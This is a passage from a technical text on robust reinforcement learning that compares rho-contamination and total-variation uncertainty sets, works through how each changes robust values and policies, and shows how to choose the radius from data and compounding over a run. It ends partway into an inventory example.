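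Lu and colleagues prove that this is the most extreme case under the direct definition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task has H steps, the robust values of any two states differ by at most (1 − (1−ρ)^H)/ρ, which is never more than 1/ρ. This bound holds because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ from any state, so at each step the agent keeps any advantage from starting in a better state with probability at most 1−ρ.

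## Which set is larger at the same radius

At the same radius ρ, the TV set contains every distribution in the ρ-contamination set, so planning with the TV set is at least as pessimistic.

### The inclusion

Take any member Q = (1−ρ)P0 + ρν of the ρ-contamination set. Subtracting P0 gives Q − P0 = ρ(ν − P0), so each probability changes by ρ times the difference between ν and P0. The distance scales the same way:

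TV(Q, P0) = ρ · TV(ν, P0) ≤ ρ

The last step holds because no TV distance exceeds 1. The distance equals ρ only if ν puts all its probability on states that have zero probability under the nominal model. At the bend with ρ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1 if the contaminated trips all end in the crash, but only 0.03 if they all end normally, because 70% of them would have ended normally anyway.

The TV set is usually not contained in the ρ-contamination set. Suppose that ρ and the nominal probability p of some next state are both strictly between 0 and 1. In the TV set, this state's probability can fall by ρ, or to zero if p is smaller than ρ. In the ρ-contamination set, it can fall by only ρp, which is less in both cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) also describes the TV neighborhood as strictly larger.

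With three next states, each with a nominal probability above ρ, the ρ-contamination set is a triangle and the TV set is a hexagon around it. This agrees with *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2023), which gives the maximum number of corners for n outcomes. The ρ-contamination set has at most n corners, and the TV set has at most n(n−1) when every nominal probability is above ρ.

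Because both sets are rectangular, the TV set contains the ρ-contamination set for whole models as well as for single transitions. Every policy's robust value is therefore no higher under TV than under ρ-contamination. A lower bound computed with the TV set also holds in every environment in the ρ-contamination set.

The comparison above assumes the direct definition of TV distance. Under the f-divergence convention, the TV set excludes crashes at the bend and can be less pessimistic than the ρ-contamination set. At ρ = 0.2, its worst-case value at the bend is 5.2, compared with 4.8 for ρ-contamination and 4.4 for TV under the direct definition.

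### The mistake in Remark 1

Remark 1 of Wang and Zou's 2021 paper states the inclusion correctly but concludes that the TV set is "less conservative" than the ρ-contamination set. In robust reinforcement learning, "conservative" usually refers to the resulting values. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, for example, associates a larger radius with a more conservative value function. In this sense, the inclusion implies that the TV set is more conservative.

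Wang and Zou minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, but that does not reverse the comparison. Their worst case is the highest expected cost in the set, and enlarging the set cannot lower that maximum. If each outcome at the bend costs 10 minus its value, the nominal cost is 4.0, and at ρ = 0.1 the worst-case cost is 4.6 under ρ-contamination and 5.0 under TV. The f-divergence convention does not make the remark correct either, because the inclusion that the remark relies on does not hold under that convention.

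The slip may come from two uses of the word "conservative". A small set is conservative in that it stays close to the nominal model, but planning with it gives less conservative values.

The mistake does not affect Wang and Zou's algorithm, which uses the ρ-contamination worst case directly. But it could mislead a designer to whom the ρ-contamination values seem too pessimistic into switching to TV at the same radius. In their 2022 paper, Wang and Zou say only that inequalities connect the two sets.

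### What each set can do to one event

Let p be the nominal probability of an event. Under ρ-contamination, its probability can range from the floor of (1−ρ)p up to (1−ρ)p + ρ. Under TV, Miranda and colleagues give the lowest probability as p − ρ, or zero if that is negative, and the highest is p + ρ, or 1 if that is smaller. At ρ = 0.1 the ranges are:

| Nominal probability | ρ-contamination | TV |
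|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 to 0.145 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 to 0.955 | 0.85 to 1 |

Suppose the event with nominal probability 0.05 is a breakdown. Its probability can roughly triple under either set, to 0.15 under TV and 0.145 under ρ-contamination. If the event is instead a lucky shortcut, the TV adversary can reduce its probability to zero, while the ρ-contamination adversary must leave at least 90% of it. The two sets therefore give similar protection against a rare bad event becoming more common, but only TV protects against a rare good event no longer happening.

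### The gap between the worst cases

The two worst-case formulas differ only in that ρ-contamination uses the nominal mean M where TV uses the lower-tail mean L, so the gap between the worst-case values is exactly (1−ρ)(M − L).

Let U be the average value over the best ρ share of nominal outcomes. The best ρ share and the worst 1−ρ share together make up the whole distribution, so M = (1−ρ)L + ρU. Replacing (1−ρ)L with M − ρU gives

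gap = (1−ρ)M − (M − ρU) = ρ(U − M)

At the bend with ρ = 0.1, the best tenth of outcomes are all fast, so U is 10. The nominal mean is 6, so the gap is 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4, which matches the difference between 5.4 and 5.0.

The lowest value, min V, does not appear in the expression for the gap. If a crash had value −100 instead of 0, both worst cases would fall by 10 and the gap would still be 0.4. The gap depends on how far the best outcomes are above the mean, so it is zero if every nominal outcome has the same value.

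As ρ rises, the gap grows while the TV adversary takes probability from outcomes worth more than the mean, and shrinks once it takes from outcomes worth less. At the bend, the gap reaches 0.4 at ρ = 0.1 and stays there until ρ = 0.8, because the normal outcome is worth exactly the mean. It then falls, reaching zero at ρ = 1, where both sets contain every distribution.

### Adding and deleting probability

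Robust statistics has names for what the two adversaries do. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* distinguishes three kinds of contamination:

- Additive contamination inserts wrong data points. The observed distribution is a mixture of 1−ρ parts clean data and ρ parts anything, which is the ρ-contamination set.
- Subtractive contamination selectively removes clean data points. After removing a share ρ, no outcome's probability can exceed its original value divided by 1−ρ.
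- General contamination removes a share ρ of the clean distribution and puts the same amount anywhere. This produces exactly the distributions within TV distance ρ.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) traces both the additive and general models to Huber's 1965 paper on testing.

The TV adversary can therefore delete a share ρ of the nominal probability mass, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and then mix in an arbitrary distribution with weight ρ. Skipping the deletion gives the ρ-contamination set. Miranda and colleagues show that the lowest event probabilities under TV have this mixture form. Similarly, Lu and colleagues prove that when min V is zero, the worst-case expected value under TV is 1−ρ times the worst case under deletion alone.

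The total loss under TV splits in a similar way. Adding probability at the worst state causes the same loss as under ρ-contamination, 0.6 at the bend. Choosing which outcomes to take that probability from adds a further ρ(U − M), or 0.4.

*Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that adding one data point can change a sample mean by any amount, while removing points does limited damage unless the data already contain extreme values. Similarly, the harm from adding probability depends on the worst state in the environment, even if the nominal model never reaches it, whereas the harm from removing probability depends only on outcomes that the nominal model already produces.

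This analogy concerns only the shapes of the sets, since in robust statistics the data are contaminated, not the deployed environment. Blanchet and colleagues explain that the statistician can therefore be optimistic and try to undo the contamination by searching for a plausible clean distribution with a low loss.

### Covering a TV set with a larger contamination radius

A designer who wants the simpler ρ-contamination formula but the protection of a TV set of radius ρ needs a contamination radius r large enough for the contamination set to contain the whole TV set.

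We can find the smallest such r from the probability floors. A state with nominal probability p can fall to p − ρ in the TV set, or to zero if p is at most ρ. The contamination set includes these distributions only if its floor, (1−r)p, is no higher. This requires r to be at least ρ/p, or 1 if ρ/p is greater than 1. The requirement is strictest for the least likely state, so the smallest radius that works is

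r = min(1, ρ/p)

where p is now the smallest positive nominal probability. This radius is also sufficient, because a distribution that meets the floor at every state belongs to the contamination set.

At the bend, the smallest positive probability is 0.1, for the fast outcome. A contamination set must therefore have radius 1 to cover the TV set of radius 0.1. At that radius it includes every distribution, so the worst case is 0. To cover a TV set of radius 0.01, the contamination set must have radius 0.1. Using the simpler contamination formula then lowers the worst case from 5.9 to 5.4, which makes the loss from the nominal mean six times as large.

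Matching the TV worst case for one particular set of values takes a much smaller contamination radius. At the bend, a contamination radius of 1/6 gives a worst-case value of 5.0, the same as TV at radius 0.1. But the contamination set at 1/6 still excludes many distributions in the TV set, including the one in which the speed limiter turns every fast outcome into a normal one.

In hypothesis testing, by contrast, doubling the radius of the additive contamination set compensates for its smaller size, up to a constant factor in the number of observations. Vallinayagam and colleagues study how many observations a test needs to tell which of two distributions produced the data. They prove that the number needed under TV contamination at level ρ is at most a constant multiple of the number needed under additive contamination at level 2ρ. The constant does not depend on the two distributions, however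 small their probabilities are.

Testing differs from planning because the adversary can contaminate both distributions that the test compares. If it cannot delete an outcome that is too common under one distribution, it can add the same outcome to the other. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* uses this trick to make two distributions indistinguishable. Planning has only one nominal distribution for each state and action, so adding probability elsewhere cannot replace a deletion.

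### Deterministic transitions

The two sets are identical when the nominal model P0 leads to a single next state s₀ with certainty. The adversary can then take probability only from s₀. The ρ-contamination set requires Q(s₀) to be at least 1−ρ and sets no positive floor for any other state. The TV distance between Q and P0 is 1 − Q(s₀), so keeping it at or below ρ imposes the same condition.

Many simulators are deterministic, such as physics engines without added noise. With such a simulator as the nominal model, ρ-contamination and TV sets of the same radius give the same robust value for every policy, so a designer can use the simpler formula without changing the value. An experiment on such a simulator also cannot show that one set is better than the other at the same radius, because any difference in results must come from the learning algorithms or from random variation in training.

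The 100-step task with one rewarding state has a deterministic nominal model, so ρ-contamination and TV both give an expected total reward of about 10 at ρ = 0.1.

The f-divergence convention is again an exception, because its TV set contains only the nominal model when the simulator is deterministic. Robust planning is then the same as ordinary planning at any radius below 1.

Adding a little noise to a deterministic simulator makes the sets differ but has little effect on the gap between their worst cases. Suppose one next state has nominal probability 1−δ and the others share δ. The gap is never larger than the average amount by which next-state values exceed their mean, counting values below the mean as zero. This average equals the average shortfall below the mean, and the most likely next state can contribute to only one of the two. The gap is therefore at most δ times the difference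 between the highest and lowest nominal values. With 1% noise and values that differ by at most 10, the gap is at most 0.1. Yet covering the TV set of radius 0.1 would require a contamination radius of 1, because some next state has a positive nominal probability of 0.01 or less, which the TV set allows to fall to zero.

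## How each set changes the chosen policy

If the radius is the same for every state and action, planning with the ρ-contamination set gives the same policy as ordinary planning with a smaller discount factor. The agent gives less weight to future rewards but does not become more careful around particular dangers. Planning with the TV set can also steer the agent away from actions that rely on rare lucky outcomes.

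### Contamination shortens the planning horizon

Wang and colleagues prove in their Proposition F.1 that a robust problem with a ρ-contamination set has the same optimal policy as the nominal model with discount factor γ(1−ρ). A short proof starts from the robust Bellman equation for this set:

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) Σ_{s′} P0(s′|s,a) V(s′) } + γρ min V

Let W be the optimal value in the nominal model with the smaller discount factor:

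W(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) Σ_{s′} P0(s′|s,a) W(s′) }

Now try V = W + k, where k is the same number at every state. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this adds γ(1−ρ)k to every action's score, so the best action stays the same. The last term becomes γρ(min W + k). The right-hand side of the robust equation is then W(s) + γk + γρ min W, which equals W(s) + k when k = γρ min W/(1−γ). The robust equation has only one solution, so

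V(s) = W(s) + γρ min W/(1−γ)

The same actions are best in both problems at every state, which proves the proposition.

Wang and colleagues work with costs and compare repeated updates of the two equations. The last lines of their proof omit a factor of γρ from the constant, but this does not affect the policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states that, in ordinary problems, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal. Both proofs rely on this fact.

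Intuitively, the worst case sends the agent to the lowest-value state with probability ρ at each step, whatever the agent has done. A choice made now can therefore affect the reward t steps ahead only if no contaminated transition happens first, which has probability (1−ρ)^t. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes ordinary discounting as a process that ends with probability 1−γ at each step.

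Even a small radius shortens the effective horizon a lot when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99:

| ρ | Equivalent discount factor | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.792 | 5 |

Under ρ-contamination, the effective horizon is at most 1/ρ, however close γ is to 1. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, contamination has the same effect on the policy as a discount factor of 1−ρ.

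### A small reward now or a larger one later

Suppose the delivery vehicle can deliver a parcel now for a reward of 1, or drive for ten steps to deliver another for a reward of 2. Either delivery ends the task, and the lowest value of any state is zero. With γ = 0.99, the nominal value of the longer trip is 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81, so the nominal policy makes the trip. With the ρ-contamination set at ρ = 0.1, the trip's value falls to 2 × (0.9 × 0.99)¹⁰ = 0.63, so the robust policy delivers the nearby parcel.

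The choice changes once ρ exceeds about 0.058. For the same two rewards, the nominal policy would accept a delay of up to 68 steps, while the robust policy at ρ = 0.1 would accept at most 6. The TV set gives the same results here because every step of the drive is certain in the nominal model.

This preference for early reward helps under some shifts but not others. If the vehicle has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, it completes the trip only 35% of the time, and the nearby parcel is the better choice. But if heavy traffic only lengthens the trip from ten steps to twelve, the trip is still worth 1.77, and the robust policy earns 0.77 less by choosing the nearby parcel.

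### TV planning distrusts lucky outcomes

The robust Bellman equation for the TV set has the lower-tail mean L(s,a) of the next-state values in place of the nominal mean:

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ) L(s,a) } + γρ min V

Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to L, so the argument used for contamination applies again and the last term does not affect the policy. The TV policy is therefore optimal with discount factor γ(1−ρ) and lower-tail means instead of ordinary means. When the lowest value is zero, Lu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a discounted robust problem in which the adversary can only remove probability.

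A choice between a sure outcome and a gamble shows the difference. Suppose two actions pay the same immediate reward and the lowest value of any state is zero. One action leads to a state worth 5 for certain. The other leads to a state worth 4.5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 11 with probability 0.1. The expected next-state values at ρ = 0.1 are:

| Planning method | Sure outcome | Gamble | Choice |
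|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 | 5.15 | Gamble |
| ρ-contamination | 4.5 | 4.635 | Gamble |
| TV | 4.5 | 4.05 | Sure outcome |

Contamination multiplies both nominal means by 0.9, which cannot change their order. The TV adversary moves the gamble's whole 0.1 chance of 11 to the worst state, which lowers the gamble's mean to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. TV planning chooses the sure outcome at any radius above 0.025. At ρ = 0.1, it would do so even if the gamble's best outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 11, because the adversary can remove all of that outcome's probability.

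This is useful when the lucky outcome is an error in the simulator, such as a gap in a barrier that lets the vehicle cut a corner on one trip in ten. It is harmful when the lucky outcome is real and the agent can keep trying for it. Suppose a gate opens on 5% of attempts and leads to a state worth 1, while a failed attempt leaves the vehicle where it was. The vehicle can also turn back at any time, which ends the task with an immediate reward of 0.2. With γ = 0.99, trying until the gate opens has a nominal value of 0.83. At ρ = 0.1, its worst-case value is 0.29 under contamination and zero under TV. The TV policy therefore turns back, while the nominal and contamination policies keep trying.

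### A larger set can change the policy less

Although the TV set contains the ρ-contamination set, it sometimes leaves the nominal policy unchanged when the ρ-contamination set changes it. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step, a bad state gives 0, and the same two actions are available in both. A careful action leads to the good state with probability 0.6. A hasty action does so with probability 0.4 but gives an extra immediate reward of 0.19.

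The good state is worth 1 more than the bad one, because the agent has the same options afterward. With γ = 0.99, the careful action's higher chance of the good state is worth 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, which is more than the extra 0.19. At ρ = 0.1, the TV adversary lowers the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3. The difference is still 0.2, so the careful action remains best. Contamination instead lowers them to 0.54 and 0.36. The difference of 0.18 is worth about 0.178, which is less than 0.19, so the hasty action becomes best.

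For a small TV radius, the formula of Kumar and colleagues subtracts γρ(max V − min V) from each action's score. If the radius is the same for every state and action, so is this penalty, and the nominal policy stays optimal at the original discount factor.

The exact result requires every action to reach the highest-value state with probability at least ρ. In most large problems, few actions can reach that state in one step, so the result rarely applies.

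### Is contamination only discounting?

Rathnam and colleagues prove that mixing the nominal probabilities with any fixed distribution that is the same for every state and action gives the same optimal policy as a smaller discount factor. A planner who assumed that contaminated transitions lead to the best state would therefore choose the same policy as one who assumed they lead to the worst state. The theorem strengthens Wang and colleagues' objection that the ρ-contamination set is very limited.

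The severity of a disaster may not affect the policy either. If the nominal model never reaches a crash, changing the crash's value from 0 to −1,000 lowers the robust values but leaves the policy unchanged. Slowing down doesn't make a crash less likely, because the adversary can cause one with the same probability after any action. The same is true of the TV set with a uniform radius, where the crash's value also enters only through the constant term.

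The equivalence also affects how to judge algorithms designed for this set. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* motivates robust Q-learning by warning that the policy from regular Q-learning can perform much worse when transitions are uncertain. This warning is reasonable if regular Q-learning uses the original discount factor γ. It is fairer to compare robust Q-learning with regular Q-learning that uses discount factor γ(1−ρ), because both then learn toward the same optimal policy.

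The set is still useful because it shows that the robust value is a lower bound on performance at the original discount factor, which a smaller discount factor alone would not show. For example, suppose a vehicle earns 1 at every step in the nominal model and γ is 0.99, so its nominal value is 100. If there is a fail state, the robust value at ρ = 0.05 is about 17, and the vehicle's expected discounted return is at least this much in every environment in the set.

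The equivalence also means that designers who plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that reflects their goals get a robust policy. This practice is common, especially when data are scarce, and Rathnam and colleagues list examples from mobile health, medicine and education. A designer who cares about γ = 0.99 but trains with 0.95 gets the optimal robust policy for a ρ-contamination set of radius about 0.04.

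Wang and Zou chose the ρ-contamination set partly because it makes their algorithm easier to analyze. The smaller equivalent discount factor also speeds up planning. At γ = 0.99, value iteration needs 459 passes to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error, but only 76 with the equivalent discount factor for ρ = 0.05.

The objection is therefore correct about the optimal policy when the radius is uniform and contaminated transitions can lead to any state. It does not apply to the robust value, and it no longer holds for the policy if the designer relaxes either condition.

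### Radii that vary between states and actions

Suppose the designer trusts the simulator less at high speed and gives faster driving a larger radius. At the bend, let a slower action have a nominal mean of 5.8 and a faster one a mean of 6.0, with equal immediate rewards. Their worst-case expected values under contamination are:

| Value of a crash | Radius | Slower | Faster | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
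| 0 | 0.1 for both | 5.22 | 5.40 | Faster |
| −100 | 0.1 for both | −4.78 | −4.60 | Faster |
| 0 | 0.02 slower, 0.1 faster | 5.68 | 5.40 | Slower |
| −100 | 0.02 slower, 0.1 faster | 3.68 | −4.60 | Slower |

With unequal radii, the value of the worst state affects the scores of some actions more than others. A worse crash lowers the scores of actions with larger radii more, so the policy can shift toward actions with smaller radii. If the lowest value is zero, the problem is still equivalent to an ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1−ρ(s,a)), which varies between states and actions. In general, no single discount factor gives the same policy.

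Rathnam and colleagues also argue for varying the amount, but their concern is estimation error. They show that lowering the discount factor acts like adding imaginary observations to the data, with more added to state-action pairs that already have more real ones. At a mixing weight of 0.1, a pair with 9 real observations gets the equivalent of 1 imaginary observation, while a pair with 900 gets 100. Estimates from little data need more correction, but this gives them less. In their experiments, adding the same number of imaginary observations to every pair worked better than lowering the discount factor.

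### Restricted replacement distributions

The equivalence also requires contaminated transitions to have the same worst destination from every state. Hwang and Hong's neighbor-restricted set violates this condition because it replaces min V with the lowest value among the current state's neighbors.

In a version of the cliff example, suppose two states have the same nominal expected next-state value, 10, but only one is next to the cliff, where a fall has value 0. At ρ = 0.1, the full ρ-contamination set gives both states a worst-case expected value of 9. If all the safer state's neighbors have value 10, the restricted set gives the safer state 10 and the state by the cliff 9. This difference favors a robust policy that keeps away from the edge.

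Within a state, the restricted worst case still lowers every action's score by the same amount, because Hwang and Hong use one list of neighbors for all actions. The restriction therefore changes the policy only by changing the values of the states that each action leads to.

### Constraints at the original discount factor

Some policies must meet a safety requirement as well as earn reward. For example, a vehicle might receive one safety point for each step within a speed limit and need its discounted total to stay above a threshold. Robust constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case safety total above the threshold. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* lets the adversary choose a different environment for each worst case.

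The method combines reward and a weighted safety total into one objective. Under contamination, this objective includes a term that depends on the lowest reward value and the lowest safety value of any state. With reward alone, the optimal policy maximizes the value of every state, including the lowest, so the term does not affect the choice. Policies can have different lowest values under the combined objective, so the term can change which policy is best. The same problem arises without constraints if the designer must choose from a limited class of policies.

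A fail state removes the difficulty by making both lowest values zero. The problem then becomes an ordinary constrained one with discount factor γ(1−ρ), but the safety threshold must still reflect the original γ. At γ = 0.95, one point per step adds up to at most 20. A radius of about 0.053 lowers the equivalent discount factor to 0.90 and the highest possible worst-case total to 10. A threshold of 9 is therefore 45% of the nominal maximum but 90% of the worst-case maximum. Scaling the threshold down to 4.5 would make the requirement easier to meet but would no longer guarantee a total of 9 after a shift.

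The paper tests this approach on a simulated car-racing task with limits on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. A baseline policy used a discount factor of 0.95, and two robust policies used 0.925 and 0.90. The experiment then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering, and scored every policy using a discount factor of 0.95. The robust policies met the constraints under more of these changes than the baseline did. For some changes to the steering, they also earned more reward.

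These results come from three random seeds on a single task, so they are limited evidence. A smaller discount factor helped under these shifts, but the results don't show that the shifts resembled contamination. The task also includes a small penalty for each second, while the theory assumes that rewards are never negative.

Ordinary planning improves a policy by choosing the best action separately in each state. The paper proves that, for uncertainty sets in general, no update rule can do this for the combined objective and also converge to the correct value of every policy for every choice of weights. The proof rules out one common family of methods but not every algorithm. The ρ-contamination set with a fail state avoids this obstacle because it is equivalent to discounting.

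### Long-run average reward

Some systems run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor, so the designer wants the highest average reward per step. We can derive the robust average under contamination from the discounted formula. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ), so multiplying a value by 1−γ turns it into an average per step:

(1−γ)V(s) = (1−γ)W(s) + γρ min W

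As γ approaches 1, the first term on the right disappears. The optimal worst-case average reward is therefore

g = ρ min W

where W is now the optimal nominal value with discount factor 1−ρ. The policy that is optimal for W is also optimal for the robust average.

To confirm this, suppose the agent follows that policy. For every distribution Q in the set, the immediate reward plus the expected value of W at the next state is at least W(s) + g. Adding this inequality over T steps cancels all the W terms except the first and last. Dividing by T and letting T grow removes those two, so the average reward is at least g. The adversary can keep every policy's average reward at or below g by sending each contaminated transition to a state where W is lowest.

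The formula can also be understood by dividing time into cycles that each start with a contaminated transition. These transitions happen once every 1/ρ steps on average, and in the worst case each one sends the agent to the state with the lowest W. The agent then earns min W on average before the next contaminated transition, or ρ min W per step.

Suppose a vehicle earns 1 per step when it works and nothing during the one step a repair takes. In the nominal model, it never breaks down again after a repair. At ρ = 0.1, W is 10 for the working state and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the repair state, so the worst-case average is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If breakdowns were permanent, the repair state would be a fail state and the worst-case average would be zero for every policy, so the average-reward objective could not be used to choose between them.

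Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (*Beyond discounted returns*, 2023) prove that (s,a)-rectangular problems with closed uncertainty sets always have an optimal policy for the worst-case average reward that needs neither memory nor randomization. Under s-rectangularity, an optimal policy may not exist. They describe finding an optimal policy efficiently in the (s,a)-rectangular case as a long-standing open problem. Contamination with a uniform radius is an easy special case because ordinary discounted planning with factor 1−ρ solves it.

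The formula g = ρ min W also holds for the TV set if W is defined with lower-tail means. Finding W is then still a robust planning problem, but its effective horizon is only 1/ρ steps.

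## What the radius means and how to choose it

In both sets, ρ is a probability that applies to a single step. Under ρ-contamination, it is the probability that an arbitrary process, rather than the nominal model, generates the next state. Under TV, it is the most that any event's probability can change. By the coupling argument, it also bounds the probability that the next state differs from the nominal one.

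### Compounding over a run

A small radius per step can allow a large change over a whole run. If a task lasts 100 steps and ρ = 0.01, the probability that no step is disturbed under ρ-contamination is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

The TV set allows just as much. While a nominal run and a shifted run are in the same state, a coupling keeps them together for another step with probability at least 0.99. They therefore match for the whole run with probability at least 0.37, and the probability of any event over the run can change by at most 0.63. If crashes never happen under the nominal model, the probability of a crash during the run can rise from zero to 0.63.

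A designer who expects a disturbance on 10% of 100-step trips should therefore set ρ to about 0.001, found by solving (1−ρ)^100 = 0.9, rather than to 0.1.

The choice of radius also depends on the length of a step. Qu and colleagues test their method on a simulated building whose heating and cooling controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At ρ = 0.01, the probability of a day without a disturbance is 0.06 for this controller and would be 0.79 for one that acts hourly. The hourly controller would need a radius of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 0.11, to have the same daily probability of a disturbance.

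These conversions assume that disturbances occur separately at each step. If one trip in ten is entirely on ice, every transition on that trip follows the icy model. A radius of 0.1 doesn't guarantee the vehicle's performance on the icy trips unless the icy model lies in the set.

### How far apart robust values can be

Compounding also explains an earlier bound by Lu and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and worst robust values over H steps is at most (1−(1−ρ)^H)/ρ. Their proof works backward from the end of the task and applies to both TV and ρ-contamination.

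Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values when some number of steps remains, and consider adding one more step at the front. The reward on that step is at most 1. The adversary can then send the agent to the lowest-value state with probability ρ, so the expected value of the next state is at most (1−ρ) times the highest value plus ρ times the lowest. The total from any state is also at least the lowest next-state value, because rewards are nonnegative. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one shows that the new gap is at most

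1 + (1−ρ)D

The gap is zero when no steps remain. Applying the rule H times gives a gap of 1 + (1−ρ) + … + (1−ρ)^(H−1), which sums to (1−(1−ρ)^H)/ρ.

This is roughly the smaller of H and 1/ρ. It is never above that number and, as a short calculation shows, never below 63% of it. For a 100-step task:

| ρ | Chance of an undisturbed run | Largest gap | Smaller of H and 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 95.2 | 100 |
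| 0.01 | 0.37 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 10 |

A useful reference point for ρ is therefore 1/H. When ρ is well below 1/H, disturbances are rare enough that the length of the task limits the gap, but when ρ is well above 1/H, the radius limits it. For example, at ρ = 0.1, extending the task from 100 steps to 1,000 leaves the largest possible gap at 10. A smaller gap also makes the robust values easier to learn from samples.

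In a discounted problem with no fixed end, the same argument gives a largest gap of 1/(1−γ(1−ρ)), which is the effective horizon of the equivalent problem under ρ-contamination. Qu and colleagues use a discount factor of about 0.997 for the building, so that the effective horizon is one day. At ρ = 0.01, the horizon would shrink to about 74 steps, or six hours.

### Sampling error sets a floor

If the nominal model comes from data, the radius must at least cover the error in the estimated probabilities. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the usual rule, which is to make the set large enough to contain the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence 1−δ.

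The standard tool is an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. It limits the L1 distance between observed frequencies and true probabilities. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) gives an elementary proof, which takes three steps when we write it for TV distance:

1. Take any event A. After n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed frequency of A exceeds its true probability by ρ or more with probability at most e^(−2nρ²).
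2. With S possible next states, there are 2^S events. The probability that at least one of them has such an error is at most 2^S e^(−2nρ²).
3. The TV distance is the largest error over all events, so the same expression limits the probability that the distance is ρ or more.

Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for ρ gives

ρ = √( ln(2^S/δ) / (2n) )

For one state-action pair, this TV radius is half the L1 radius in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), because TV distance is half the L1 distance. With 10 next states, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, 2^S/δ is 1,024/0.05 = 20,480, and its natural logarithm is 9.93. Dividing by 2,000 (twice the number of samples) and taking the square root gives a TV radius of about 0.07.

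That radius is large for a long task because, at γ = 0.99, it cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 13. Quadrupling the data only halves the radius, so shrinking it to 0.01 would take about 50,000 samples of this one state-action pair.

The radius depends more on the number of next states than on the number of state-action pairs covered at once. For one pair with 10 next states and 1,000 samples, the radius is 0.070. With 100 next states instead of 10, it rises to 0.19. Covering 50 pairs at once, each with 10 next states and 1,000 samples, raises it only to 0.083. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* describes the size of the set as growing linearly with the number of states, but by its own formula the radius grows roughly with the square root of that number, and the number of samples needed for a given radius grows linearly.

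The inequality is also conservative. If the ten next states are equally likely, the average TV error after 1,000 samples is only about 0.04. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter bounds on the L1 error. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* instead optimizes the set to give the highest guaranteed return at a fixed confidence level.

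Data usually cover some state-action pairs better than others, so the formula gives them different radii. With 10 next states, a pair with 100 samples gets a radius of 0.22 and a pair with 10,000 gets 0.022. The robust policy then tends to choose actions that the data cover well.

Ramani (2023), in *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, proves for TV and several other distances that, under this approach, the robust value is with high probability a lower bound on the robust policy's value in the true model. If the radius shrinks to zero as the data grow, both values converge to the best achievable value in the true model. Ramani also tested a range of radii on problems with known true models, including machine repair, and recorded for each radius the robust policy's true value and how many of 100 datasets gave a valid lower bound. A designer can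 use such a simulation to look for a radius smaller than the formula's that still gives a valid bound often enough.

### Adding a shift to the estimation error

The L1 inequality bounds only estimation error. A radius set from it would shrink almost to zero after a million samples of dry-road driving, but the vehicle would be no safer on a wet road. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer prescribes the set's shape and size separately from the samples.

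The TV radii for estimation error and for a shift can be added to cover both. Suppose the estimate of every event's probability is within 0.07 of its dry-road value, and rain changes no event's probability by more than 0.05. Every event's wet-road probability is then within 0.12 of its estimate, so a set of radius 0.12 around the estimate contains the wet-road model. A smaller radius may be enough, because the error and the shift can partly cancel.

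Contamination radii combine in almost the same way. If every true nominal probability is at least 1−ρ₁ times its estimate, and every shifted probability is at least 1−ρ₂ times its nominal value, then every shifted probability is at least (1−ρ₁)(1−ρ₂) times its estimate. The combined radius is therefore ρ₁ + ρ₂ − ρ₁ρ₂.

ρ₁ is hard to find because small absolute errors can be large relative errors. Suppose a next state has a true probability of 0.001. In about 26% of datasets with 1,000 samples, it appears at least twice, so its estimated probability is at least 0.002. The ρ-contamination set around the estimated distribution then contains the true distribution only if its radius is at least 0.5.

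### Carrying over a known shift in demand

Sometimes the designer knows more about the cause of a shift than about the transitions. Lu and colleagues use the example of a shop that orders stock once per period. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods, and the action is the order size. The next stock level is the current stock plus the order, up to the storage limit, minus random demand. If the backlog passes a fixed limit, the shop enters a fail state.

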